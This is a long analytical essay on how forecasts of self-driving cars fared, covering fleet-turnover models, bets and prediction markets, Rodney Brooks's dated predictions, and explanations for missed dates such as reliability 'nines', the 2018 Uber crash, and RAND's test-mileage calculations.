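| 2035 | 19% | 1% | 75% |
| 2040 | 39% | 6% | 100% |
| 2045 | 61% | 19% | 100% |
| 2050 | 81% | 39% | 100% |

If the launch comes ten years late, the curve shifts by ten years. A forecaster who expected a 2020 launch would predict that 39 percent of cars could drive themselves by 2040, when the correct figure would be 6 percent. The last column shows that even with no reluctant buyers, turnover is slow enough that half the fleet would not be replaced until ten years after launch.

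Real turnover is slower than in the example because some cars last much longer than 20 years. Litman puts a normal full turnover at about three decades. But a new technology's share of miles driven grows faster than its share of the fleet, because people drive newer cars more. By his figures, cars more than ten years old make up about half of the fleet but only a fifth of the miles driven.

### How far Litman's dates have moved

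Bansal and Kockelman's *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* reports that Litman's 2015 edition expected self-driving cars to make up about half of new sales and 30 percent of the fleet by 2040. In the 2026 edition, Litman writes that they probably won't reach half of sales until 2045. His forecast thus moved back five years over 11 years, a much slower slip than in McKinsey's surveys. But a table in the same edition shows them reaching half of sales only in the 2050s, which would make the slip at least ten years.

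Litman bases his curve on earlier car technologies, most of which spread slowly. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to become nearly standard in America, and airbags took 25, with a federal mandate at the end. These technologies are a better comparison than smartphones, which many optimists chose, because cars cost far more than phones and last longer. However, some of his evidence is out of date. The 2026 edition still gives electric cars about 1 percent of sales, a share they passed years ago, so a reader who relied on that figure would underestimate how quickly a new kind of car can spread.

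The launch year is a bigger weakness. Litman writes elsewhere in the same edition that reliable Level 5 driving may be five years away or may need another 25, which puts it between 2031 and 2051. His curve assumes a launch before 2031, though he allows for early cars with limited abilities. By his own estimate, the launch date is uncertain by 20 years, and the example shows how much difference even ten years would make.

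### A model with no launch delay

Bansal and Kockelman tried to improve on earlier models by asking what people would pay. In June 2015 they surveyed Americans about their cars, their plans to buy or sell, and how much they valued various kinds of automation. They used 2,167 of the responses to simulate the country's private cars up to 2045.

In each simulated year, a household may sell a car, buy one, replace one, add equipment or do nothing. The simulation picks among these choices at random, with probabilities determined by the survey responses. If the household buys a new car and is willing to pay at least the current price of full self-driving, the car comes with it. Owners cannot add it to a car they already have. The paper calls full self-driving Level 4, which was the highest level on the American government scale it uses.

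Bansal and Kockelman ran eight scenarios with different prices, regulations and growth in what people would pay. The price of full self-driving starts at $40,000 in 2015 and falls by 5 or 10 percent a year, depending on the scenario. About 59 percent of survey respondents would pay nothing for it, and the rest would pay an average of about $14,200.

In the eight scenarios, 2.0 to 5.5 percent of private cars could drive themselves by 2020, and 5.2 to 19.4 percent by 2025. The real share was zero in both years. The country had roughly 250 million cars and light trucks, so even the lowest forecast for 2020 meant about five million self-driving vehicles.

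The model failed because it set a price for self-driving technology without accounting for when the technology would be invented. Simulated households could buy a self-driving car in 2016 if they were willing to pay enough, although nobody was selling one. The detailed survey of demand could not correct this error because a lack of demand did not cause the delay.

In the scenarios, 24.8 to 87.2 percent of private cars have the technology in 2045. The highest figure depends on the strange assumptions that the amount people will pay grows by 10 percent a year for 30 years, which would raise the average among those willing to pay from $14,200 to nearly $250,000, while the price falls to about $1,700. Even then, about 13 percent of cars lack the technology, probably because many households still own older ones.

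Expert forecasts span a similarly wide range. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a study in which 20 experts in the Netherlands worked through scenarios for 2050 and predicted that between 7 and 61 percent of vehicles would be fully automated, depending on how far government policy restricted or encouraged automation.

### Taxis and software updates

Bansal and Kockelman left out shared self-driving cars, which turned out to be the first kind the public could use. How often households replace their cars matters much less for taxis, because a company can buy thousands at once. It can also spread the extra cost of each car over many paying passengers. Each taxi makes many trips a day, so a fleet that is tiny next to the number of private cars can still carry a noticeable share of a city's trips. Litman, by contrast, expects taxis, buses and long-haul trucks to be among the first vehicles to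 automate, because drivers' wages are a large part of their costs.

Musk's plan to turn existing Teslas into robotaxis with a software update would not have required replacing any cars. Had it worked, the fleet could have changed almost at once rather than along an S-shaped sales curve. But the computers in Tesla's older cars are not good enough for unsupervised driving, so the plan now depends partly on how quickly people replace old hardware.

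## Bets, prediction markets and sceptics' forecasts

Survey respondents lose nothing when they are wrong, and many of the questions they answered left "self-driving" undefined. Both sides of a bet have something to lose, and they must agree in advance on what will count as self-driving. People have been betting on driverless cars since at least 2010. Others have risked their reputations by publishing predictions with dates and promising to score them. On the whole, these forecasters did better than the executives, though some results depended on clauses about invitations, suburbs or remote staff.

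### Paul Christiano's dozen bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets, and he lost.

Christiano put the chance at 60 percent in April 2016. If he was right, an even-odds bet would earn him an average of 20 cents for each dollar staked. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he wanted to test a general idea rather than make money. The idea was that seven years is a long time and people are too sure that current limitations will last. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50 percent.

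When the deadline came, only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. San Francisco was less clear, because Waymo and Cruise both had waiting lists there and many Cruise users could ride only at night and in half the city. One reader counted eight cities by including places where Cruise was operating or had announced plans, but even eight would have been too few to win the bets.

The dozen losses amount to one miss, because the bets were all about nearly the same event. The Brier score, a standard way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better. Christiano's 60 percent scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent. He now thinks he should have said 30 to 40 percent, which would have scored about 0.12. He also thinks 10 percent would have been as unreasonable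 as 60, although it would have scored 0.01. He could be right, since one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 10 or 35 percent was the better estimate.

Christiano recalls that almost everyone he asked thought 50 percent was too high, and that the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. That same year, Ford was announcing driverless taxis for 2021 and nuTonomy for 2018. Christiano's sample was small, and he was remembering it seven years later, but it suggests that some people in the industry privately expected much less than its executives were promising.

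After losing, Christiano forecast a median of 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. That put the date at January 2026, about a month before Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas. Waymo did so on 24 February 2026, when it admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) and KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

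Stricter counts make the error a little larger. Orlando's metropolitan area is large, but the city itself is not among the 50 largest. Without Orlando, the tenth city is San José if it is counted separately from San Francisco. Otherwise it is Nashville, where service opened in April.

The February riders also needed invitations. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) announced that anyone could ride in Miami and Orlando from April, and Waymo dropped the waiting list in Nashville on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). Dallas followed on 4 August and Houston on 20 August, according to Waymo. If a city counts only once anyone can download the app and ride, the tenth metropolitan area qualified by 20 August, about seven months after Christiano's date.

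He had some luck. He first wrote two years, changed it to 2.5 within a minute, and told readers to take the change as a sign of how unstable his numbers were. But he also said he would bet at even odds on July 2028, and he would have won with about two years to spare. Even his original forecast slipped by only two years and seven months, about a third of the time it allowed. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis has so far slipped by three and a half times the time it allowed.

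Some of the 2016 bets also required a service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, after allowing for days when bad weather stopped the cars. Christiano's median forecast for meeting this requirement was 3.5 years, or January 2027. A service that ran on 90 percent of days would need about 56 percent of commute endpoints inside its operating area. Waymo covers 50 square miles of Nashville, roughly a tenth of the city's land, so a service will probably meet the requirement later than he forecast.

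### Wagers on Philadelphia and Level 5

In *A Bet*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2010) describes a much older wager, for $500, with the economics writer Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet that on her sixteenth birthday, in 2026, a person without a licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The car could be a taxi, but it had to be generally available, and nobody could help guide it from inside or "over the air".

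Nobody sells that trip in December 2026, so Lee's side has won or will win by the end of the year. His reasoning was partly right. The path from a prototype to a product is longer than people expect, and he was right that software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. But he expected timid regulators to delay approval beyond 2026 and an authoritarian Asian government to go first, whereas Arizona had a public service by 2020.

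The choice of route mattered because someone without a licence can already sleep through a driverless ride across Phoenix or Los Angeles. In 2010, one commenter suggested that requiring a trip from Washington to Philadelphia might win Lee the bet. Lee's ban on remote guidance could also have caused a dispute if the route had been open to driverless cars.

In March 2022, Jeff Atwood announced a larger bet with John Carmack in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Atwood co-founded the programmers' site Stack Overflow, and Carmack co-created the video game *Doom*. Carmack bet that by 1 January 2030, Level 5 cars would be commercially available for passenger use in major cities, defined as any of the ten most populous in the United States. The loser will give $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity the winner chooses.

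If they had chosen Level 4, Carmack would already have won, because Waymo carries passengers in at least six of those ten cities. But they chose Level 5, and Atwood is the favourite because no company claims to have reached it with three years left. He bet against it because he thought everyone was underestimating the difficulty.

The terms could still be disputed. Atwood explains Level 5 as a car that does all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies, while the passenger only picks a destination. By 2029 a taxi might do that on every street in Houston but be unable to leave the city. It would give passengers what Atwood describes but would still be Level 4 on the SAE scale, so Atwood should win the bet.

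Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, were more optimistic about Level 5 than most specialists. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* had a price of 48 percent for the end of 2029, the date closest to Carmack's deadline. Its terms were stricter than those of Carmack's bet in one respect, since ordinary consumers in both the United States and Europe had to be able to buy the car. Litman's earliest date for reliable Level 5 driving is about 2031. The Manifold price looks too high, but traders had little reason to correct it because doing so would tie up their play money for years.

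### Polymarket and Tesla's invitation list

People on Polymarket trade shares for real money. A share pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies a 12 percent chance. One contract asked whether Tesla would launch a driverless robotaxi service before July 2025. Tesla opened its service in Austin on 22 June, but most of the people who had bet on a launch lost.

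According to Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*, the terms allowed an employee to ride in the car or monitor it remotely as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat or actively drove, so Tesla's monitor in the front passenger seat was acceptable. But a member of the general public had to be able to summon the car, and the terms excluded services for invited testers, while Tesla was admitting only people it had invited. The terms also excluded a car delivering itself from the factory, which a Tesla did that same week.

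*Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that by the morning of 30 June, with $7.2 million staked, the price had fallen to 2 percent. One account had spent roughly $50,000 on 420,000 shares, at about 12 cents each, which would have paid $420,000. Electrek found a bettor, possibly the same one, who lost $50,000 on what Musk had called a "money-making opportunity". Another lost $28,000 and then staked $27,000 on the end of July, when the odds were 21 percent.

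The low price before the launch was a good forecast of whether the contract would pay, but it would have misled anyone who hadn't read the terms and took it as the chance that Tesla would start carrying passengers in June. Polymarket later offered the same terms with a deadline of 31 October, and Struct, a site that tracks trading, shows $12 million in volume from 1,081 traders.

Polymarket's traders did worse on Tesla's software for private owners. Around the time of the Austin launch, Electrek reported odds of 59 percent that Tesla would release unsupervised Full Self-Driving by the end of 2025. The odds fell after the launch, when people saw the safety monitors. They reached their lowest point since trading began in May after Tesla's October earnings call, according to Sherwood News. Tesla released no such software that year.

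Other sites wrote different rules for much the same event. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required Level 4 and no safety driver, and resolved to "no" on 3 July 2025. Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* required 10,000 rides with no human available as a backup, and also resolved to "no". Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* had a deadline of the end of August but was still open in December, at a price of 10 percent. Its organisers called the passenger-seat monitors "a big monkey wrench no one anticipated".

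Seven years earlier, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) had the opposite rule on invitations. Rides for Waymo's selected early riders counted as a service "open to the public", even with an operator in the car, provided the operator was not in the driver's seat. The site closed the question in March 2018, more than three months early, apparently because it judged that Waymo had met the terms. Under Polymarket's rule, the answer would have been "no" until October 2020.

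### Forecasts of Waymo's expansion

Forecasters did well at predicting how many places Waymo would serve when it had already announced its plans. The site Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and involves no betting. In November 2024, the median answer to its question *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024) was 4.1, with half of the forecast probability between 2.7 and 5.8. The correct answer was four: Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia. Waymo had already said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in early 2025, so the forecasters mostly had to decide whether to believe it.

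A counting rule decided the result of a similar Manifold market, *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve*, which covered the end of 2025. In January 2025, the price was 45 percent for four or five areas and 30 percent for six or seven. The price for six or seven had risen to 83 percent by July, and that range proved correct. Waymo served five cities by Brooks's count, but the American government treats San José as a separate metropolitan area, which made six. Good Judgment Open used the same definition and had to remind its forecasters of it in November 2025.

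In December 2024, traders in Manifold's *How many top-50 US metros will Waymo serve* market favoured 9 to 16 metros by the end of 2026, giving that range a 40 percent chance. Only ten people had traded, so the percentages are weak evidence. Waymo now serves 15 or 16 of the top 50 metros, so the favoured range will probably prove correct, though one or two more openings in December could push the total into the next range.

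Forecasters were less sure about Cruise. In October 2024, a year after the company's accident, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 24 percent chance of operating a rider-only ride-hailing service on January 1, 2026, in response to a question by the user lbiii. General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi service two months later.

Another Metaculus question, *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020), drew about 200 forecasters. In January 2025 the median date was 23 December 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date after 2028. By November 2025 the median for any company's service had moved about ten weeks earlier, to 10 October 2026, whereas Musk's dates had moved later. The median for Tesla alone was June 2027.

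Traders in Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* disagreed most about whether services that used remote staff should count. The question concerned 1 January 2025 and traded at 73 percent on 30 November 2024. Each city needed more than 300,000 people and a service with no "test, backup or remote human driver". One trader listed ten qualifying cities, six of them in China. Another replied that the Chinese services relied heavily on remote staff and that none should count. The first answered that asking a helpline which lane is blocked does not make the person on the phone a driver. Traders also disagreed about waiting lists, and several sold their positions because they couldn't tell how the question's author would rule.

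The 73 percent therefore combined a forecast about taxis with a guess about the ruling. Suppose the chance of "yes" was 95 percent if remote helpers were allowed and 5 percent if they were not. A price of 73 percent would then mean that traders put the chance of the looser interpretation at about three in four, and one could learn almost nothing from it about how fast the technology was spreading.

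### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most are no-earlier-than forecasts. The table lists those about driverless taxis and the streets they use.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in December 2026 | Score |
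|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Chandler in October 2020 | Held, if Chandler does not count |
| Such taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten in 2026, with cars that work only as taxis | Held |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | No city has done it | Almost certain to hold |
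| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo serves about 15 metropolitan areas | Almost certain to hold |
| Driverless taxis in a major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Anyone has been able to ride with Waymo in San Francisco since June 2024 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Neither has a service | Open |

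In mid-2026 Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double its number of cities during 2026 and did not see how it could then quintuple that number in 2027. He was right to call it early, because Waymo's total would be perhaps 20 even counting large suburbs, such as Mesa in Arizona, that are among the 100 biggest cities in their own right. The company would still need about 30 more in 13 months.

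The prediction about a first service was a closer call than Brooks's scorecards suggest. Waymo opened in Chandler less than three months before 2021. Most people would call Chandler a suburb, not a major city, but it has about 280,000 people and is one of the 100 biggest US cities, the group Brooks used for his 50-city prediction. His own objection was that Waymo staff oversaw the cars remotely.

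### San Francisco and the 2032 prediction

Brooks's prediction about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points is the most open to challenge. He wrote in 2018 that such a service would do what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already did, and that it would not arrive before 2032 even in part of a city. In a January 2025 comment, reprinted in his 2026 scorecard, he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" and had come eight years before he expected it. In one of his early scorecards, Brooks used red, meaning that he was "provably wrong", for events that arrived before their no-earlier-than dates, but he has not marked this prediction red.

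One of his two defences is that people still help the cars, so Waymo has not delivered what everyone was promising in 2018. He puts this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he predicted but rest on a lesser achievement. He has treated Waymo this way consistently since his January 2021 scorecard.

But Brooks gave up this defence for the 50-city prediction. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's towards it, because "the world has changed out from under me". The two predictions are in the same table and use the word "driverless" in the same way, so if Waymo's cars count towards the 50 cities, they also count for San Francisco. Brooks kept his stricter standard for the San Francisco prediction, which would fail without it, and relaxed it for the 50-city prediction, which would hold either way.

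The strict standard is also hard to apply. Brooks contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots of his own company, Robust AI, which have no remote operators. But he adds that workers can take hold of a robot and redirect it, so the robots get human help too. He doesn't say how rarely a taxi must need help to count as driverless. If the standard is no help at all, Waymo could serve every American city for decades without disproving his prediction.

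His other defence is better because it concerns the words he used. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, whereas a conventional taxi usually would. But in his 2018 list he distinguished arbitrary points from dedicated stops marked like bus stops, and Waymo's service is much closer to the arbitrary kind. A short walk at the end of some rides is too small a difference to make the prediction correct. By any ordinary reading it failed in June 2024, seven and a half years before its date.

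Brooks still has a much better record than the executives he criticises, whether or not remote help disqualifies a service. If it does, none of the 18 forecasts on his slide that had fallen due has come true, and all of his taxi predictions stand. If it doesn't, about four of the executives' 18 have come true, and Brooks got one prediction wrong, or two if Chandler counts as a major city.

### Why a no-earlier-than forecast is easier to get right

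A no-earlier-than forecast is correct if the event happens in the named year, decades later or never. Suppose an event had a 5 percent chance of happening in each year from 2018 on, if it had not happened already. Someone who said "not before 2028" would have a 60 percent chance of being right, which is 0.95 to the tenth power. Someone who named 2028 as the exact year would have a 3 percent chance.

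A forecast that something will not happen before a given date also counts as fully correct no matter how long after that date it happens. In 2018 Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and some readers thought him far too pessimistic. The share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He scores this prediction as correct but admits that it was probably "wildly optimistic".

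A "not before" forecast has no built-in advantage over a deadline, however. "Not before 2028" and "by the end of 2027" are opposites, so exactly one of them must be right. Sceptics have an advantage because they choose the side that is usually right about new technology and are free to pick a distant date. A 2018 prediction of no driverless taxis before 2100 would already have proved wrong, and nobody could have planned anything around it.

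A fair test of a forecast is whether it contradicted what others were saying at the time, as Brooks's early dates did. When he wrote that even a restricted service would not come to a major city before 2021, executives at General Motors, Ford and Lyft expected self-driving cars by 2020 or 2021. He was taking a real risk, and that prediction came within three months of being plainly wrong.

Brooks has done worse when he also named a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and no later than 2031. The earliest date is about to prove correct, but he now says the latest date is "in grave danger" because almost no city has considered such a ban. He also predicted that suborbital tourist flights would start running more than once a week between 2022 and 2026. Both companies that offer these flights have paused them, so he has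 already counted the later date as a miss. Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall, and these two predictions support that.

His recent judgements about Tesla were too pessimistic. In March 2025 he predicted that Waymo and Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States over the next ten years, and that "no one else matters". In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". The Cybercab began carrying passengers that September, which proved him wrong within nine months. By December Tesla had unsupervised cars in four times as many metropolitan areas as Zoox, although the ten-year prediction still has most of its time left.

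## Why the dates were missed

An engineering problem can explain why driverless cars took so long, but not why so many people expected them sooner, since a forecaster who had understood the problem would have named a later date. In *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at the ride-hailing company Lyft asked why self-driving is "always 5 years away". Their examples were forecasts of five years by Google's Sergey Brin in 2012, four years by the investor Sam Altman in 2015, and five years by Ford's engineers in 2016.

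People have blamed the missed dates on rare situations on the road, the difficulty of proving safety, overconfidence, the need to raise money, accidents, regulators and costs. Each would have led to a different pattern of errors, so comparing the predicted dates with what happened can help show which mattered.

### A perfect ride in 2014

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He recalled the ride in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview.

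The ride was weak evidence because a demonstration shows how a car performs on a typical trip, while a company that removes the driver has to worry about the worst trips. Even a car that failed on half its trips would have a 50% chance of completing a single demonstration perfectly.

Karpathy calls the rest of the work a "march of nines", as Musk did in 2026. In Karpathy's experience, each added nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. The table shows what the first five nines mean for 500,000 rides, about as many as Waymo gives in a week.

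| Nines | Rides without a failure | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 500 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 50 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 |

Jain and colleagues use a figure of about five crashes per million miles for American drivers, or one crash in 20,000 ten-mile rides. If every failure caused a crash, a robotaxi would need between four and five nines of reliability (99.99% to 99.999% of rides without a failure) to match the human crash rate. If every failure were fatal, it would need almost seven nines to match the human death rate.

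Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one about every two years. At that pace, a car that worked 90 percent of the time would need another seven to ten years to reach five nines, or 99.999 percent. After the first two years it would work 99 percent of the time, and someone who measured progress in percentage points would think it was nearly finished, even though it still had to gain three of the four nines it needed.

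Even assuming that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work may be too optimistic. Each added nine makes failures ten times rarer, so a test fleet of the same size needs ten times as long to encounter the same number of them. Engineers relied on those failures. Jain and colleagues explain that when a safety driver took over, the engineers learned which part of the software to fix.

Fixing the software was also slow. Most companies at the time used hand-written rules to choose the car's path. The software scored possible paths on factors such as comfort, distance from other cars and obedience to traffic law, and engineers set the weight of each factor. They had to add factors and weights for each new kind of situation, and moving to another city could take years of staff time. Testing new software by replaying recorded drives on a computer was of limited help because the recorded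 traffic did not react to the car. If the new software drove more slowly than the recorded car had, the replay showed the traffic behind hitting it, a collision that would never have happened on the road.

Jain and colleagues wanted to replace the rules with software that learns from hundreds of millions of miles of human driving. They were promoting their own approach, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the old one. But data alone has not been enough either. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He had earlier suggested 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla passed 10 billion miles later in 2026, but its customers still have to supervise their cars.

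If rare situations were the main cause of delay, demonstrations should have come first, then services in easy places, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere (Level 5) last. The record fits this order. Waymo began in a sunny suburb and reached its first snowy city nearly six years later, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

Musk's missed coast-to-coast drive was only a demonstration, and Tesla could choose the route and try again, but it still required a car far more reliable than one that can impress a passenger for half an hour. The trip is about 2,800 miles long. A car that needed help once every 1,000 miles on average would finish it without help only about 6 percent of the time.

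### A failure that was not rare

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best evidence that rare situations weren't the only problem. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

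The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Even with a correct label, it might not have predicted this, because it did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

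Before the March 2018 crash with a jaywalker, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for it. Uber's team of more than 1,000 people had still left this common situation uncovered, but fixed it within six months. When Uber simulated the crash with new software by September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

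Some of the early delay came from gaps in basic abilities, such as handling jaywalkers. This makes the forecasts of 2016 and 2017 look worse, because a company with such gaps was further from a working robotaxi than one held up only by rare situations.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

A company could have a car that was safe enough and still be unable to prove it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe enough. They start with the easiest case, in which the test cars kill nobody.

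Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that their cars are no worse than human drivers set F at the human rate and ask how far they must drive before a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of being luck:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so F, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is this small, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The answer is therefore 3/F, or about 275 million miles. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance.

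A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about twelve and a half years to complete the test. Google's fleet had 55 cars in 2016 and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. At that rate, the test would have taken more than a thousand years.

By the same method, one death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to see 96 deaths to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100.

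Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven the 275 million miles needed in the easiest case, in which there are no deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it passed 275 million in July and probably had around 350 million by early December. It is unclear whether Waymo meets the condition of no deaths, because it doesn't publish deaths separately. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. If each of the three had killed someone, Waymo would need about 710 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

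The calculation also treats all the miles as a test of one unchanging car, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. In an exchange between safety engineers, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that others had since explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the paper ignored similar work in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. If he is right, anyone forecasting driverless cars in 2012 could already have known how hard it would be to prove them safe.

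But the difficulty of proving safety explains little of the delay to the first services. If companies had waited for proof, none would have opened a service before 2026. Waymo had been selling rides in Chandler for more than three years when its researchers published a comparison with human drivers in 2024, based on only 7.1 million driverless miles. Tesla had driven 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 2026.

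Companies relied on other evidence when they launched. Waymo's engineers rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Injury rates are also easier to test than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. By the RAND formula, about four million miles without an injury would be enough for such a test.

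### Judging a project by its own plan

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a common mistake they called the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a project will take by thinking through the steps of their own plan and ignore how long similar projects took. A plan leaves out problems nobody has encountered yet, so even honest, experienced planners make estimates that are too short.

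Kahneman's own example was a team he had assembled to write a school textbook, which its members expected to finish in about two years. He then asked one of them, an expert on such projects, how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, though his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

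Forecasters who make this mistake learn little from a missed date, because they base the next date on a new plan. Musk's dates fit this pattern well. Since 2020 he has repeatedly predicted that autonomy would be finished in six to 11 months, and Tesla told California's regulators that he was extrapolating from recent improvement. The march of nines may explain why his earlier forecasts so often said two years. If each nine took Tesla about two years, and Musk could see only the failures blocking the next one, he would always have thought Tesla was two years from finishing. This is speculation, but it would explain the forecasts without assuming that Musk was dishonest.

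People should also forecast better once they have similar projects of their own to look back on, and Waymo's forecasts did improve. In 2018, when Waymo had no public service, it planned for up to 20,000 Jaguars but ended up with fewer than a fifth of that number. By the time it promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, it had already opened in three metropolitan areas, and it kept both promises.

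The planning fallacy does not explain why the public was wrong, because the thousands of people who told the Delft researchers that most cars would drive themselves by 2030 were not planning projects of their own. They may have picked up their dates from the many news reports about other people's plans.

### Ten days in the spring of 2019

A less charitable explanation is that early dates were useful to the people who gave them. A near date can help a company attract investors, sell unfinished software, recruit engineers and avoid looking slower than its rivals.

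Tesla needed money when Musk made his million-robotaxi forecast on 22 April 2019. In its letter to shareholders that week, Tesla (2019) reported a loss of $702 million for the first quarter. Its cash had fallen by $1.5 billion in three months, to $2.2 billion, mainly because it had repaid $920 million of debt. On 2 May, the company set out to raise at least $2 billion by selling new shares and bonds.

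Musk used self-driving to sell the offering. On a call with potential investors that day, he described autonomy as fundamental to Tesla and as its way to become a "half-trillion dollar market cap company", according to two listeners cited in Bloomberg News' *Elon Musk said to make US$500B autonomy pitch to investors* (2019). Axios' *Tesla's long-shot robotaxi plan* (2019) put the offering at $2.7 billion, and Tesla (2019) reported net proceeds of $2.4 billion and a cash balance of $5 billion in its next quarterly letter.

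The forecast and the fundraising were connected by more than their dates, but that doesn't prove Musk invented the forecast to raise money. He had promised full self-driving within a year in November 2018, and in February 2019 he said he was certain that a car would be able to complete whole trips that year. In April he added the part most useful to an investor, a fleet of a million cars that would each earn $30,000 a year. He also planned to buy about $10 million of the new shares himself, according to Tesla's *Prospectus Supplement* (2019). That is slight evidence of sincerity, since the sum was small compared with what he already owned.

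Being wrong cost Tesla little. Its market value passed $500 billion in November 2020, when it had no robotaxis at all.

The other incentives are harder to test. Tesla had been charging customers for Full Self-Driving for years, and its promises about customers' cars are the most overdue, but those cars also face the hardest version of the problem, which could also explain the delay. In 2016, BMW, Ford and Lyft all named 2021 in their forecasts. They may have been trying to keep up with one another, or they may have been reading the same news. There is no evidence on whether recruiting influenced the forecasts.

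Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because people who gained nothing from an early date also tended to predict too early. The public's date was far too early, and the AI researchers' date for replacing truck drivers probably is too. Christiano also expected self-driving cars in ten cities too soon, even though he had money at stake on being right.

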